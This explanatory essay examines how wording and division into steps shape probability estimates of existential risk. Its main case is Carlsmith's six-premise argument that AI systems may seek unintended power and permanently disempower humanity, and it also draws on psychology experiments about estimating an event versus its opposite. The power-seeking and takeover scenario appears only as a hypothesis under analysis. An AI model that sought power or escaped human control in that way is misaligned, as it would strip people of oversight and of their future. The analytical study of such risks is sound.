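# Framing effects and structural bias in probability estimates of existential risk

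## How wording and division can each change a risk estimate

An existential catastrophe destroys humanity or permanently and drastically reduces how good its future can be. Forecasters have no past cases to count, so they rely on judgment, and the form of the question can sway that judgment. A framing effect is a change in an estimate caused by describing the same event in different but logically equivalent words. Structural bias is a predictable error caused by how a forecaster divides the event into parts, however those parts are worded.

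Public forecasts of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) differ enormously. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), quoted the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20% and added that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Much of this spread is disagreement about AI. Some could come from the wording of the question or the steps people take to answer it, and some surely comes from people using the same name for different questions.

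Distinguishing the effects of wording from those of division requires a few rules of probability and an estimate whose calculation is public. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published such an estimate in 2021, dividing it into six steps and assigning a probability to each.

### The rules that estimates have to obey

A probability here is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0% and 100%, that something will happen. Someone who gives an event a 5% probability should find it about as surprising as drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty. Two people can give the same event different probabilities without either making a logical error, because they have different evidence or weigh it differently.

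One person's probabilities for an event and its negation must add up to 100%, a rule called complementarity. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 5% chance is therefore committed to a 95% chance of avoiding it, whether or not that figure feels right.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The chain rule uses conditional probabilities to combine steps:

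P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Suppose rain falls on 30% of days in some town, and the pavement is wet on 35% of days because street cleaners sometimes hose it down on dry days. Rain always wets the pavement, so the chance of rain and a wet pavement on the same day is 30% × 100%, or 30%. Multiplying 30% by 35% gives 10.5%, about a third of the right answer, because 35% is the chance of a wet pavement across all days rather than on rainy days.

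### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The paper examines the worry that by 2070 people will build AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, and will permanently lose control to them. Its argument concerns "APS systems" (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help those plans.

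Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 21% |
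| High-impact failure: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The premise about high-impact failure shows how conditioning can change an estimate. Carlsmith gave it 65%, even though he expected early warnings and strong commercial motives to help prevent a mistake as large as a trillion dollars of damage. He did so because the argument already assumes by that point that safe systems are much harder to build and that people have strong reasons to build APS systems anyway. A reader who forgets those assumptions will probably give a lower estimate.

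Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the six claims without the conditions. That suits a philosopher who wants to dispute them individually, but probabilities for his version would not generally multiply to the right total, because the claims are not independent. Thorstad also shows how dividing the argument lets critics dispute different steps. Some doubt that anyone will build AI this powerful by 2070. Others question whether the worst kind of disempowerment will happen, or deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Thorstad himself disputes the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power useful and so pursue it, an idea that supports the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. Two people who put the overall risk at 5% and 50% can go through the six premises to find where they disagree. Carlsmith said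 that one of his main reasons for offering numbers was to make this kind of disagreement easier.

Carlsmith soon raised his own 5% estimate. In a March 2022 lecture, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he put the risk above 10%. He had mainly raised his probabilities for the premises running from incentives to disempowerment, but had not settled on new values for them. A note he added to the report in May 2022 also gives "more than 10%". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are now building will destroy humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline for that figure and did not break it down into the six premises, so it is hard to say whether his estimate had risen since 2022.

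The argument still uses the 2070 deadline, which appears in the 2025 statement by Carlsmith that Thorstad follows. By late 2026, AI progress had made the 65% for timelines much too low. When Carlsmith chose that number, forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus expected the first artificial general intelligence around 2038. In May 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark put more than 60% on AI systems capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028. That is close to Carlsmith's probability, but for a date 42 years earlier, and the ability would meet most of his definition. The same *Axios* article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But the timelines premise requires much less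 than that, and Carlsmith deliberately defined it to include systems that might pose little threat. With more than four decades left before 2070, a figure in the high nineties is easier to defend than 65%.

If the timelines premise rises to 100% and the other five numbers stay unchanged, the product rises only from 5.1% to 7.9%. But the other numbers should probably change too. In explaining his 40% for alignment difficulty, Carlsmith remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem, and a forecaster who expects APS systems by 2030 cannot rely on that reasoning.

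### Wording, division and coverage

The ways an estimate can change are easier to separate in a simpler case. An engineer wants to estimate the probability that a dam will fail in the next fifty years. She puts the chance of a major flood in that time at 50%, and the chance that the dam fails if the flood comes at 20%. If we assume for now that only such a flood can break the dam, the probability of failure is 50% × 20%, or 10%.

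The question can also be worded to ask for the probability that the dam survives. The dam survives if no flood comes (50%) or if a flood comes and the dam holds (50% × 80%, or 40%). The total is 90%, as complementarity requires.

The engineer could also keep the original wording and change the division. She might split the failure into the water topping the wall, which has a 40% chance given a flood, and the wall giving way, which has a 50% chance given that the water has topped it. Her product is 50% × 40% × 50%, which is again 10%. If she skipped the steps and gave a single probability for the failure itself, that should also be 10%. A coherent forecaster, whose probabilities obey the rules above, reaches the same answer however the question is worded or divided. Real forecasters do not have a complete set of conditional probabilities in their heads. They form each answer when asked, so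 the wording or the division can affect it.

The dam could also fail in an earthquake. Suppose this gives it a 4% chance of failing if no flood comes. With a 50% chance of no flood, this adds 50% × 4%, or 2 percentage points, and raises the total probability of failure from 10% to 12%. The engineer can answer 10% when a colleague asks how likely it is that a flood will come and the dam will fail, and 12% when he asks how likely the dam is to fail at all, because these are different events. She makes a mistake only if she reports 10% as the total probability of failure. The difference of 2 percentage points is a coverage gap, which is the probability of reaching the outcome by routes that the listed steps leave out.

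Both changes came up when Carlsmith circulated his draft in a 2021 forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In the comments, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster is the same as 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which struck him as "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith took the worry seriously, but replied that 5% sometimes seemed too high to him as well. As a partial check on wording and division, he had included an appendix of reworded and shortened versions of the argument, some of them framed in terms of the probability of avoiding catastrophe.

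Carlsmith said explicitly that the product of his six numbers is a lower bound, even for the one kind of catastrophe he studied. It leaves out APS systems built out of scientific curiosity rather than strong incentives, dangerous ones deployed by accident, and systems that fall short of the APS definition but seek power anyway. He suggested adding "a percentage point or two" for such cases, which would make them roughly a sixth to a quarter of the total. In the forum discussion, he said only that he did not think they made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, double the headline figure, with all six numbers unchanged.

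A broader definition of the event includes still more catastrophes. Carlsmith, for instance, left out those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, because they do not depend on AI systems seeking power for themselves. One commenter on the draft warned that a narrow definition can lower an estimate simply by moving some of the danger into another category, and asked for overall figures alongside the specific one.

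Equal numbers can mislead for the same reason. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported that Evan Hubinger saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. Carlsmith's 2022 estimate was also "more than 10%", but it covered nearly fifty years and required only that humans permanently lose power and that this ruin their future, even if nobody died. Hubinger is therefore much more worried than the matching figures suggest.

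### The biases Carlsmith expected

Carlsmith listed three ways in which a many-step estimate like his could go wrong.

The first item on his list is weak conditioning. People may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. This is a subtler form of the wet pavement error, in which the forecaster knows she should assume rain but still pictures a fairly dry day.

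In the 2022 lecture, Carlsmith also worried that the number of premises in his own setup was pushing the estimate down, and he noted that the choice of how many to include can be arbitrary. If a forecaster is reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, each extra premise tends to lower the combined probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can reach at most 81% with two premises and 53% with six, however strong the evidence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for an error that consists mainly of weak conditioning and overly moderate probabilities.

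Last, the conclusion might be true even if some of the premises are false. Carlsmith said that this problem, the coverage gap, applied to his argument. Better conditioning would not close the gap, because a forecaster could get all six conditional probabilities right and still understate the chance of catastrophe, as the engineer does when she forgets about earthquakes.

All three concerns would make the estimate here too low. Carlsmith countered that someone who forecasts the conclusion directly, or in two broad steps, may never notice how many separate things have to happen before it comes true. He had a background sense that his scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. A commenter on the draft made a related case from geopolitical forecasting, where people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and working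 through the intermediate steps tends to lower their estimates. Carlsmith thought splitting the argument into even more premises might be worthwhile for this reason, although he did not try it. Evidence against multiplying many steps is therefore not yet evidence for estimating the conclusion directly, since a direct estimate may contain errors that nobody can see because the steps were never written out.

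### Consistency and accuracy

An estimate is biased if it tends to miss the truth in a particular direction. We can check most forecasts for bias by comparing them with what happens. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, her forecasts are about right if it rains on about seventy of them and too low if it rains on ninety.

No such series exists for existential catastrophe, and what happens by 2070 will add little to one. If humanity dies out by then, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave catastrophe a 5% chance will have given the actual outcome 95%, and a forecaster who gave catastrophe 20% will have given it 80%. That result would favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.19 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind about who was the better judge.

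Carlsmith ran into this difficulty when Bensinger asked what evidence could raise his estimate above 5%. Some of the evidence he named concerned the premises, such as less reason to expect that warnings would lead to correction. The rest was evidence that the field lacks. He wrote that he would raise his estimate if a large, established body of experts reached a much higher figure with models as good as those in climate science, or if people with a record of correctly predicting catastrophes of this broad type decades ahead put the risk of this one above 5%.

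Consistency is far easier to test than accuracy, because the test requires no knowledge of what will happen. If a person gives a catastrophe a 5% probability and avoiding it 80%, her answers break complementarity, and at least one must change. If her estimates for the six steps multiply to 5% but she gives the whole event 20%, her answers break the chain rule. Neither contradiction shows which answer is closer to the truth, and both answers could be badly wrong. Passing the test does not establish accuracy either, since a forecaster who gives catastrophe 1% and avoiding it 99% is as consistent as one who gives 90% and 10%.

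An experiment can show that negative wording or a six-step division produces lower estimates than an equivalent question. To conclude that those estimates are too low, one also needs either similar questions with known answers or an argument for trusting one format over the other.

Even the more modest finding can't be established with a single forecaster. When Carlsmith put low and high values into his premises, the total ranged from about 1% (0.1% in the draft) to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind that day. If he had answered a reworded question on a different afternoon and given an estimate five points higher, no one could have said whether the wording was responsible.

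## Restating the argument as a case for survival

The appendix to Carlsmith's report contains three reworked versions of his argument. One shortens the six premises to three. The other two turn the claims around, so that each describes a way for humanity to avoid the catastrophe instead of a step towards it. Carlsmith put a probability on every claim, and every version came out at about 5% for catastrophe or about 95% for avoiding it. This agreement does not show that the wording had no effect on him, because he had set out to make the individual numbers consistent, and consistent numbers had to give matching totals.

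### The three versions

The "shorter negative" version keeps the timelines premise at 65%. It drops the premise about incentives and gives 35% to alignment difficulty, the claim that safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive enough to deploy. The last three premises become a single claim, that deployed systems seeking power in unintended ways will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this 20%, so the product is:

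0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.0455

Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty a 40% chance in the six-premise version and 35% in the shorter one. He explained that he lowered it because the shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and without those incentives an unsafe system is less likely to look worth deploying. He gave strong incentives an 80% chance and alignment difficulty a 40% chance given them, which accounts for 32 of the 35 percentage points. The other 3 must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives, so his numbers imply a 15% chance of alignment difficulty in those cases.

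The "shorter positive" version negates the same three claims in order. APS systems will not become possible and affordable (35%). If they do, safe ones will not be much harder to build (65%). If they do and safe ones are much harder, the deployed systems still will not disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (80%). Humanity needs only one of these claims to be true, and each matters only if the ones before it have turned out false. The probability of avoiding the catastrophe is therefore a sum:

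0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.9545

The first term is the chance that APS systems never become possible. The second is the 65% chance that they do, multiplied by the 65% chance that safe ones are not much harder to build. The two figures match by coincidence. The third term covers futures in which APS systems become possible and safe ones are much harder to build, but humanity still survives.

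The "same-length positive" version does this for all six premises.

| Way of avoiding the catastrophe | Probability, if every way above it has failed | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems do not become possible and affordable | 35% | 35.0 |
| There are no strong incentives to build them | 20% | 13.0 |
| Safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 60% | 31.2 |
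| No unintended power-seeking causes damage on the scale of $1 trillion | 35% | 7.3 |
| The power-seeking does not grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 60% | 8.1 |
| The disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe | 5% | 0.3 |
| Total | | 94.9 |

The total of 94.9% is the chance of avoiding this particular series of events, which is not quite the chance that humanity will be fine. The restated argument has the same coverage gap as the original, which now makes the estimate of survival too high.

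### Why the totals agree

Each figure in the last column of the table is a drop in the original argument's running product. That product starts at 100% and falls to 65% after the timelines premise, 52% after incentives and 20.8% after alignment difficulty, so the drops are 35, 13 and 31.2 percentage points.

This works for any argument of this form. Suppose it has n premises, with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, each conditional on all the earlier premises. Let Pₖ be the product of the first k of them, and let P₀ be 1. The argument first fails at step k if the first k − 1 premises are true and the next one is false. The probability of that is:

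Pₖ₋₁ × (1 − pₖ) = Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ

An argument can first fail at only one step, so the chances of failing at each step add up to the chance that it fails at all:

(P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂) + … + (Pₙ₋₁ − Pₙ) = P₀ − Pₙ = 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ

Everything between the first and last terms cancels, leaving one minus the original product, whatever the probabilities are. Someone who gave 99% to each of the six premises would get 94.1% for catastrophe and 5.9% for avoiding it, and those figures would add up to 100% just as Carlsmith's do.

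The proof applies only when the two versions have the same steps, so it does not connect the three-premise argument to the six-premise one. Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 4.55% for the three premises and 5.14% for the six. Both round to 5%, but the three-premise figure should be at least as high as the six-premise one. The shorter version drops a requirement and adds none, so any future in which all six premises are true is also one in which the three are true. Raising the three-premise figure to 5.14% would require a probability of about 22.6% for the last premise, instead of 20%.

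Carlsmith gave all his premises probabilities in multiples of five percent and regarded small differences as noise, so this difference is probably due to rounding. Still, it is the only disagreement among the totals, and it comes from how he divided the argument, since both versions use the same wording.

### What the positive wording was for

Carlsmith said in the report that he had shortened the argument to counter biases from the number of premises, and reversed the wording to counter "some other possible framing effects". He later explained the reversal in replies he added throughout *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by Nate Soares, a colleague of Bensinger's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that the positive version was mainly meant for people who think it "more virtuous" to be sceptical, and who therefore assign low probabilities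 to claims of any kind.

Suppose a reader privately agrees with all of Carlsmith's numbers but, out of caution, lowers the probability of each claim she sees by a tenth, so that 40% becomes 36%. If she sees the six original premises, she arrives at 2.7% for catastrophe. If she sees the six reversed claims, she arrives at 92.2% for avoiding catastrophe, which leaves a 7.8% chance of it. Her second estimate is nearly three times her first, although her opinion about AI is the same. Her probabilities for catastrophe (2.7%) and for avoiding it (92.2%) also add up to only about 95%, when complementarity requires 100%.

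The positive wording reverses the direction of her bias without removing it. Neither of her answers is the 5.1% she believes. A forecaster who knew she had this habit would have reason to look at both versions but not to prefer the positive one.

Rewording the argument would not remove another motive for low estimates, the fear of looking alarmist. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Bensinger complained that public writing on the subject tends to treat a very high probability of catastrophe as extreme and a very low one as conservative. Carlsmith agreed that people might lower their numbers to avoid looking alarmist, but added that they might also raise them to err on the side of caution. Someone afraid of looking alarmist will give low numbers to the steps towards catastrophe and high numbers to the ways of avoiding it. Her answers can be consistent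 even if her estimate of the risk is too low. Reversing the claims is therefore much less likely to expose this bias than a general reluctance to agree with claims.

### Why the agreement is not a test

Across the two positive versions, Carlsmith reversed nine claims. In every case, his probabilities for the claim and its negation add up to exactly 100%. He said that he had tried to make his probabilities "consistent across the board", and the simplest way to do that is to subtract each original number from 100%. Such exact agreement would be remarkable if he had thought about each reversed claim afresh, since his overall estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

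He doubted that the exercise did "all that much" to ward off biases or framing effects, especially because he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises, but he called it perhaps a start. In a footnote, he added that he had found the cross-checking at least somewhat helpful. He published the reworked versions without commentary, so readers cannot tell whether he changed any of his numbers as a result.

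Making the numbers consistent erases the evidence that a test for framing effects would need. Suppose he had first given 40% to the premise about disempowerment. Later, without looking back, he considers the chance that the power-seeking stops short of disempowering nearly everyone, and writes down 45%. The two answers add up to 85% rather than 100%. Such a gap between first answers to the same question, asked in opposite words, would be a sign of a framing effect. If he then notices the problem and changes the 45% to 60%, the published versions agree and no longer show the gap.

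Such a gap is easier to see in a single premise than in the totals. If the premise about disempowerment is given 45% instead of 60% in the positive version, that version yields a 92.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the original yields a 5.1% chance of catastrophe. These add up to 98% instead of 100%, so a 15-point discrepancy in the premise becomes a 2-point discrepancy in the totals. It shrinks because the premise matters only in the 13.5% of futures where the four earlier premises are true.

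The two versions being compared must also divide the argument in the same way. Comparing the shorter positive version with the original six premises would mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the number of steps, and those two versions do not describe quite the same event. A proper test would need many people, each shown only one version.

### What rewording can catch

The restatement is still useful to a reader checking her own estimate. She can assign a probability to each negation before looking at the original, and see whether the probability she is committed to feels wrong.

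The premise about disempowerment is a good candidate for restating. Carlsmith's 40% means that if AI systems have already sought power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, there is a 60% chance that humanity avoids permanent disempowerment. His reasons were that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control, and that the world might respond effectively after a disaster on that scale. But he also wrote that things would be "looking dire" by then, so a reader may feel that 60% is too hopeful. If she lowers it to 40%, the probability of the premise rises to 60%, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 5.1% to 7.7%.

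Carlsmith himself considered a change of this kind, though he was prompted by an argument about AI rather than by the rewording. Soares had argued that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising the premise to link the two outcomes more closely.

The positive version also shows more clearly where the expected survival comes from. In Carlsmith's original numbers, the largest share, 35 percentage points, comes from the chance that APS systems won't be possible by 2070. Raising the timelines premise to 100%, roughly where AI progress has put it, still leaves a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but more than half of that, 48 points, depends on safe systems not being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones.

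The check works only if the reader negates each claim exactly, which can be awkward. The negation of alignment difficulty is broader than "alignment will be easy". The premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to deploy, so it is also false if both are hard to build. Carlsmith took that possibility seriously. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance, and thought that regulation, liability and the threat of a backlash would make doubtful systems less attractive. A reader who gives "alignment will be easy" only 30% has therefore not contradicted his 60% for the full negation, because she has estimated a narrower event.

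The check won't detect an error that shifts a premise and its negation by equal amounts in opposite directions. If weak conditioning made 40% too low for disempowerment, then 60% is too high for its negation by the same amount, and the two still add up to 100%. Soares objected that the positive version, in which any one failed step is enough for survival, did not address the bias he suspected in splitting the argument into steps. Carlsmith confirmed that he had meant the positive version to address the wording.

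### Starting from survival instead

An argument for survival can also start without the premises of an argument for catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne described four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The arithmetic is the same as in Carlsmith's positive versions, with each way given a probability assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the probability that all four fail is 6.25%.

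"AI Survival Stories" starts from survival for a reason similar to Carlsmith's for rewording his argument. The paper observes that people who hear a story of destruction naturally point out how speculative it is, and it aims to make sceptics explain how humanity will survive. A person who gives only 10% to each of the four ways of surviving ends up with a 66% chance of destruction, whereas giving 10% to each of four steps towards destruction would produce a 0.01% chance. The paper treats this shift in the burden of proof as an advantage, and it may well improve the debate. But as a way of estimating the probability, it is open to the same bias in the opposite direction.

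Starting from scratch allows a check that Carlsmith's restatement could not provide. Leonard Dung, who has made his own argument for AI catastrophe, pointed out in a commentary that listing routes to catastrophe and listing ways to survive tend to miss different things. A list of routes to catastrophe gives a lower bound on the risk, as Carlsmith's premises do. A list of ways to survive will probably be incomplete too, so the risk it implies is an upper bound. If someone's lower bound were 30% and their upper bound 20%, at least one would have to be wrong. Carlsmith's original and reversed arguments leave out the same routes, so they can never conflict in this way as long as each pair of probabilities adds up to 100%.

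In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that the bound is much too high. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. He could stay away for a reason not on the list, but that would be unusual. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because people have seen many friends miss parties but have never seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

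Nobody can yet run Dung's check on the two published arguments, because they cover different events. Cappelen and colleagues considered a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's deadline was 2070. They also did not count a future in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith might well count that as permanent disempowerment.

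## What experiments show about asking for an event or its opposite

Carlsmith meant the positive version of his argument for readers who give low probabilities to claims of any kind. Their probabilities for catastrophe and survival add up to less than 100%, so their answer about survival implies a higher risk than their answer about catastrophe. Psychologists have found people who answer this way, but they have also found people whose two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Asking these people about survival makes the risk look smaller.

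### A theory in which the wording makes no difference

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In their theory each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. She compares the support for the event in the question with the support for its alternative:

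P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If the evidence for rain tomorrow seems to a forecaster three times as strong as the evidence for a dry day, she gives rain a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If she is asked about a dry day instead, she compares the same two amounts of evidence and answers 25%, so her two answers add up to 100%.

Tversky and Koehler expected some changes in how an event is described to affect people's probability estimates, such as listing the separate forms it could take. But they reported that when there were only two possibilities, people's estimates for the two added up to 100%, a property called complementarity.

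Paul Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does Not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, agreed that the numbers people give for an event and its opposite commonly add up to 100%, but doubted that their feelings of certainty balance in the same way. When he measured certainty with words instead of numbers, the feelings did not balance. One possible reason is that people know percentages should total 100 and adjust their answers to fit, as Carlsmith did on purpose.

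Other researchers found that even the numbers could fail to add up. Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, observed totals both above and below 100%, and revised the equation so that people can treat the outcome named in the question differently from the one left unnamed. A simplified version of this idea multiplies the support for the unnamed outcome by a weight, w:

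P(A, when the question names A) = s(A) / (s(A) + w × s(B))

A weight of 1 gives the original equation. Suppose someone judges the evidence for survival to be 19 times as strong as the evidence for catastrophe. If she weighs both sides equally, she estimates a 5% risk of catastrophe.

| Weight on the unnamed outcome | Risk if the question names catastrophe | Risk implied if the question names survival | Total of the two answers |
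|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 2.6% | 107% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 93% |

The totals differ from 100% by only 7 points, yet in both unequal cases one wording gives nearly four times the risk that the other does. So for a rare event, the wording can greatly change the estimated risk even when the two answers add up to nearly 100%. Which wording gives the higher estimate depends on whether people give the unnamed outcome too little weight or too much.

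### Living to 85 or dying by 85

The clearest evidence that people can neglect the unnamed outcome comes from questions about their own deaths. *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief* (Payne, Sagara and colleagues, 2013) reports three studies with about 2,300 people. In the first, an online survey of 1,444 Americans, half gave the chance that they would live to a certain age or older, and the other half gave the chance that they would die at that age or younger.

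According to a summary of the research in the Alliance for Lifetime Income's *New Takes on the Annuity Puzzle* (2022), people in the first group gave themselves, on average, a 55% chance of being alive at 85. People in the second group gave themselves a 68% chance of being dead by then, which implies a 32% chance of being alive. The two averages add up to 123% instead of 100%. The totals in the other two studies were 122% and 124%. Each person saw only one wording, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the answers from two groups of similar people were incompatible.

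The effect also appeared outside the United States. Teppa, Thorp and Bateman (2015), in *Family, friends and framing*, surveyed about 2,100 people in the Netherlands and about 2,100 in Australia, who answered in chances out of ten. The table shows these answers as percentages, with the chance of dying converted to the implied chance of survival.

| Age reached | Netherlands, asked about living | Netherlands, asked about dying | Australia, asked about living | Australia, asked about dying |
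|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 76% | 63% | 75% | 53% |
| 85 | 52% | 38% | 60% | 35% |
| 100 | 13% | 9% | 26% | 13% |

The last row is the most relevant to forecasts of catastrophe, because few people expect to reach 100. In the Netherlands, the averages under the two wordings differed by less than four percentage points, but the higher was more than a third larger than the lower. In Australia, people asked about living to 100 gave themselves twice the chance of reaching it as people asked about dying before then.

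In these comparisons, the researchers discarded impossible answers, such as a higher chance of being alive at 95 than at 85. Teppa and colleagues got more invalid answers to the question about dying, which some people may have misread. Because more people were discarded from one group than the other, the remaining groups may differ in more than the wording of their question.

People's estimates of their own survival can be checked against records of how long people live. Payne and colleagues compared respondents' answers with figures from the US Social Security Administration. With either wording, people underestimated their chances of reaching ages below 80 and overestimated their chances of reaching ages above 80. The question about living raised all the estimates of survival, so it gave more accurate answers for the younger ages, while the question about dying gave more accurate answers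 for the older ones. Neither wording was more accurate overall, because which one helped depended on whether people were already too pessimistic or too optimistic. There is no life table for civilisations that could show which is true of extinction forecasts.

Changing only the form of the answer can also reverse the effect. Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, asked 417 people in Britain about their life expectancy. Some gave percentages for a series of ages, as in the earlier studies, and the question about dying shortened their life expectancy by about seven years. Others named the age they would live to or die by, and the question about dying added about three years. The reversal appeared again in a nationally representative British survey, where people expected on average to die at 83.5 but to live only to 81.7. Comerford and Robinson could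 not explain it.

### Totals below 100%

When Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked people difficult questions in 1999, people's probabilities for the two possible answers added up to less than 100%. This could happen because a claim seems weakly supported to someone who knows little about it. For example, someone who knows nothing about two obscure liquids might say there is a 40% chance that the first freezes at a higher temperature than the second. If asked instead whether the second freezes at a higher temperature, she would know just as little and might say 40% again.

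The psychologist David Mandel (2015) wrote in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* that most studies of such pairs have found totals below 100%. That is hard to reconcile with Windschitl's remark that the numbers commonly add up to 100%, and suggests that the result depends a good deal on the task.

Mandel gave eight problems to 43 trainee analysts at a Canadian military intelligence school. In each, a person belonged to one of two equally large groups, and the trainees learned how common some attribute was in each group and whether this person had it. They gave the probability that the person belonged to Group A, then the probability for Group B. On average, the two added up to 91%. After the trainees had a short lesson in drawing the numbers as a tree of cases, the average total on a matching set of problems was 99%.

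Much of the shortfall seems to have come from confusing two conditional probabilities. Suppose 42% of Group A smokes, 2% of Group B smokes, and the mystery person is a smoker. The chance that he belongs to Group A is 42/(42 + 2), or about 95%, and the chance that he belongs to Group B is about 5%. Someone who mistakes each group's smoking rate for the chance that a smoker belongs to that group will answer 42% and 2%, for a total of 44%. The trainees' totals averaged 83% on problems where this mistake would produce a low total and 99% on problems where it would produce a total above 100%. Forecasters of existential catastrophe have no such table of frequencies to misread, so we can infer little from this shortfall about how they would answer.

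Before the lesson, over half the trainees, excluding three who mostly answered 50%, gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that added up to 100% on all eight problems. Mandel thought the layout had probably helped them be consistent, because the two questions came one after the other. Earlier studies had found fewer consistent answers when other tasks separated the questions.

The three trainees he set aside show how someone can pass the test without having an opinion. A person who says 50% because she has no idea will say 50% again to the opposite question, and her answers will add up to 100%. This is common. Comerford and Robinson cite a large American survey from 2006 in which 23% of people gave themselves exactly a 50% chance of living to 75. In a follow-up question, only 37% of those people said they thought the two outcomes were equally likely.

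Large inconsistencies need not come from wording. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, analysed the answers of 553 Americans who had judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states. For a given state, the sum of a person's two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 25 percentage points. This average ignores the direction of the difference, so it would be 25 points if half the people had totals of 125% and the other half 75%, even though the average total would be exactly 100%. Careless or changeable answers would produce the same figure without pushing a group's estimate of risk up or down.

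Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 the same questions. The probabilities that GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, gave for each event and its opposite added up to within 0.01 percentage points of 100%. But it rated Trump more likely to win Georgia, which Biden won.

### Judging a number that is already known

The best-known experiments on positive and negative wording give people a number and measure how they rate the thing it describes, rather than asking them to estimate a probability. People rate the same minced beef more highly when it is labelled 75% lean than when it is labelled 25% fat. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth called this attribute framing in a 1998 review of framing effects.

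The equivalent for existential risk would be to tell one group that experts see a 5% chance of catastrophe, tell another that experts see a 95% chance of avoiding it, and ask both how much governments should spend on prevention. A difference in their answers would matter for policy, but it would not show that the groups estimated the risk differently, since both could believe the figure they were given.

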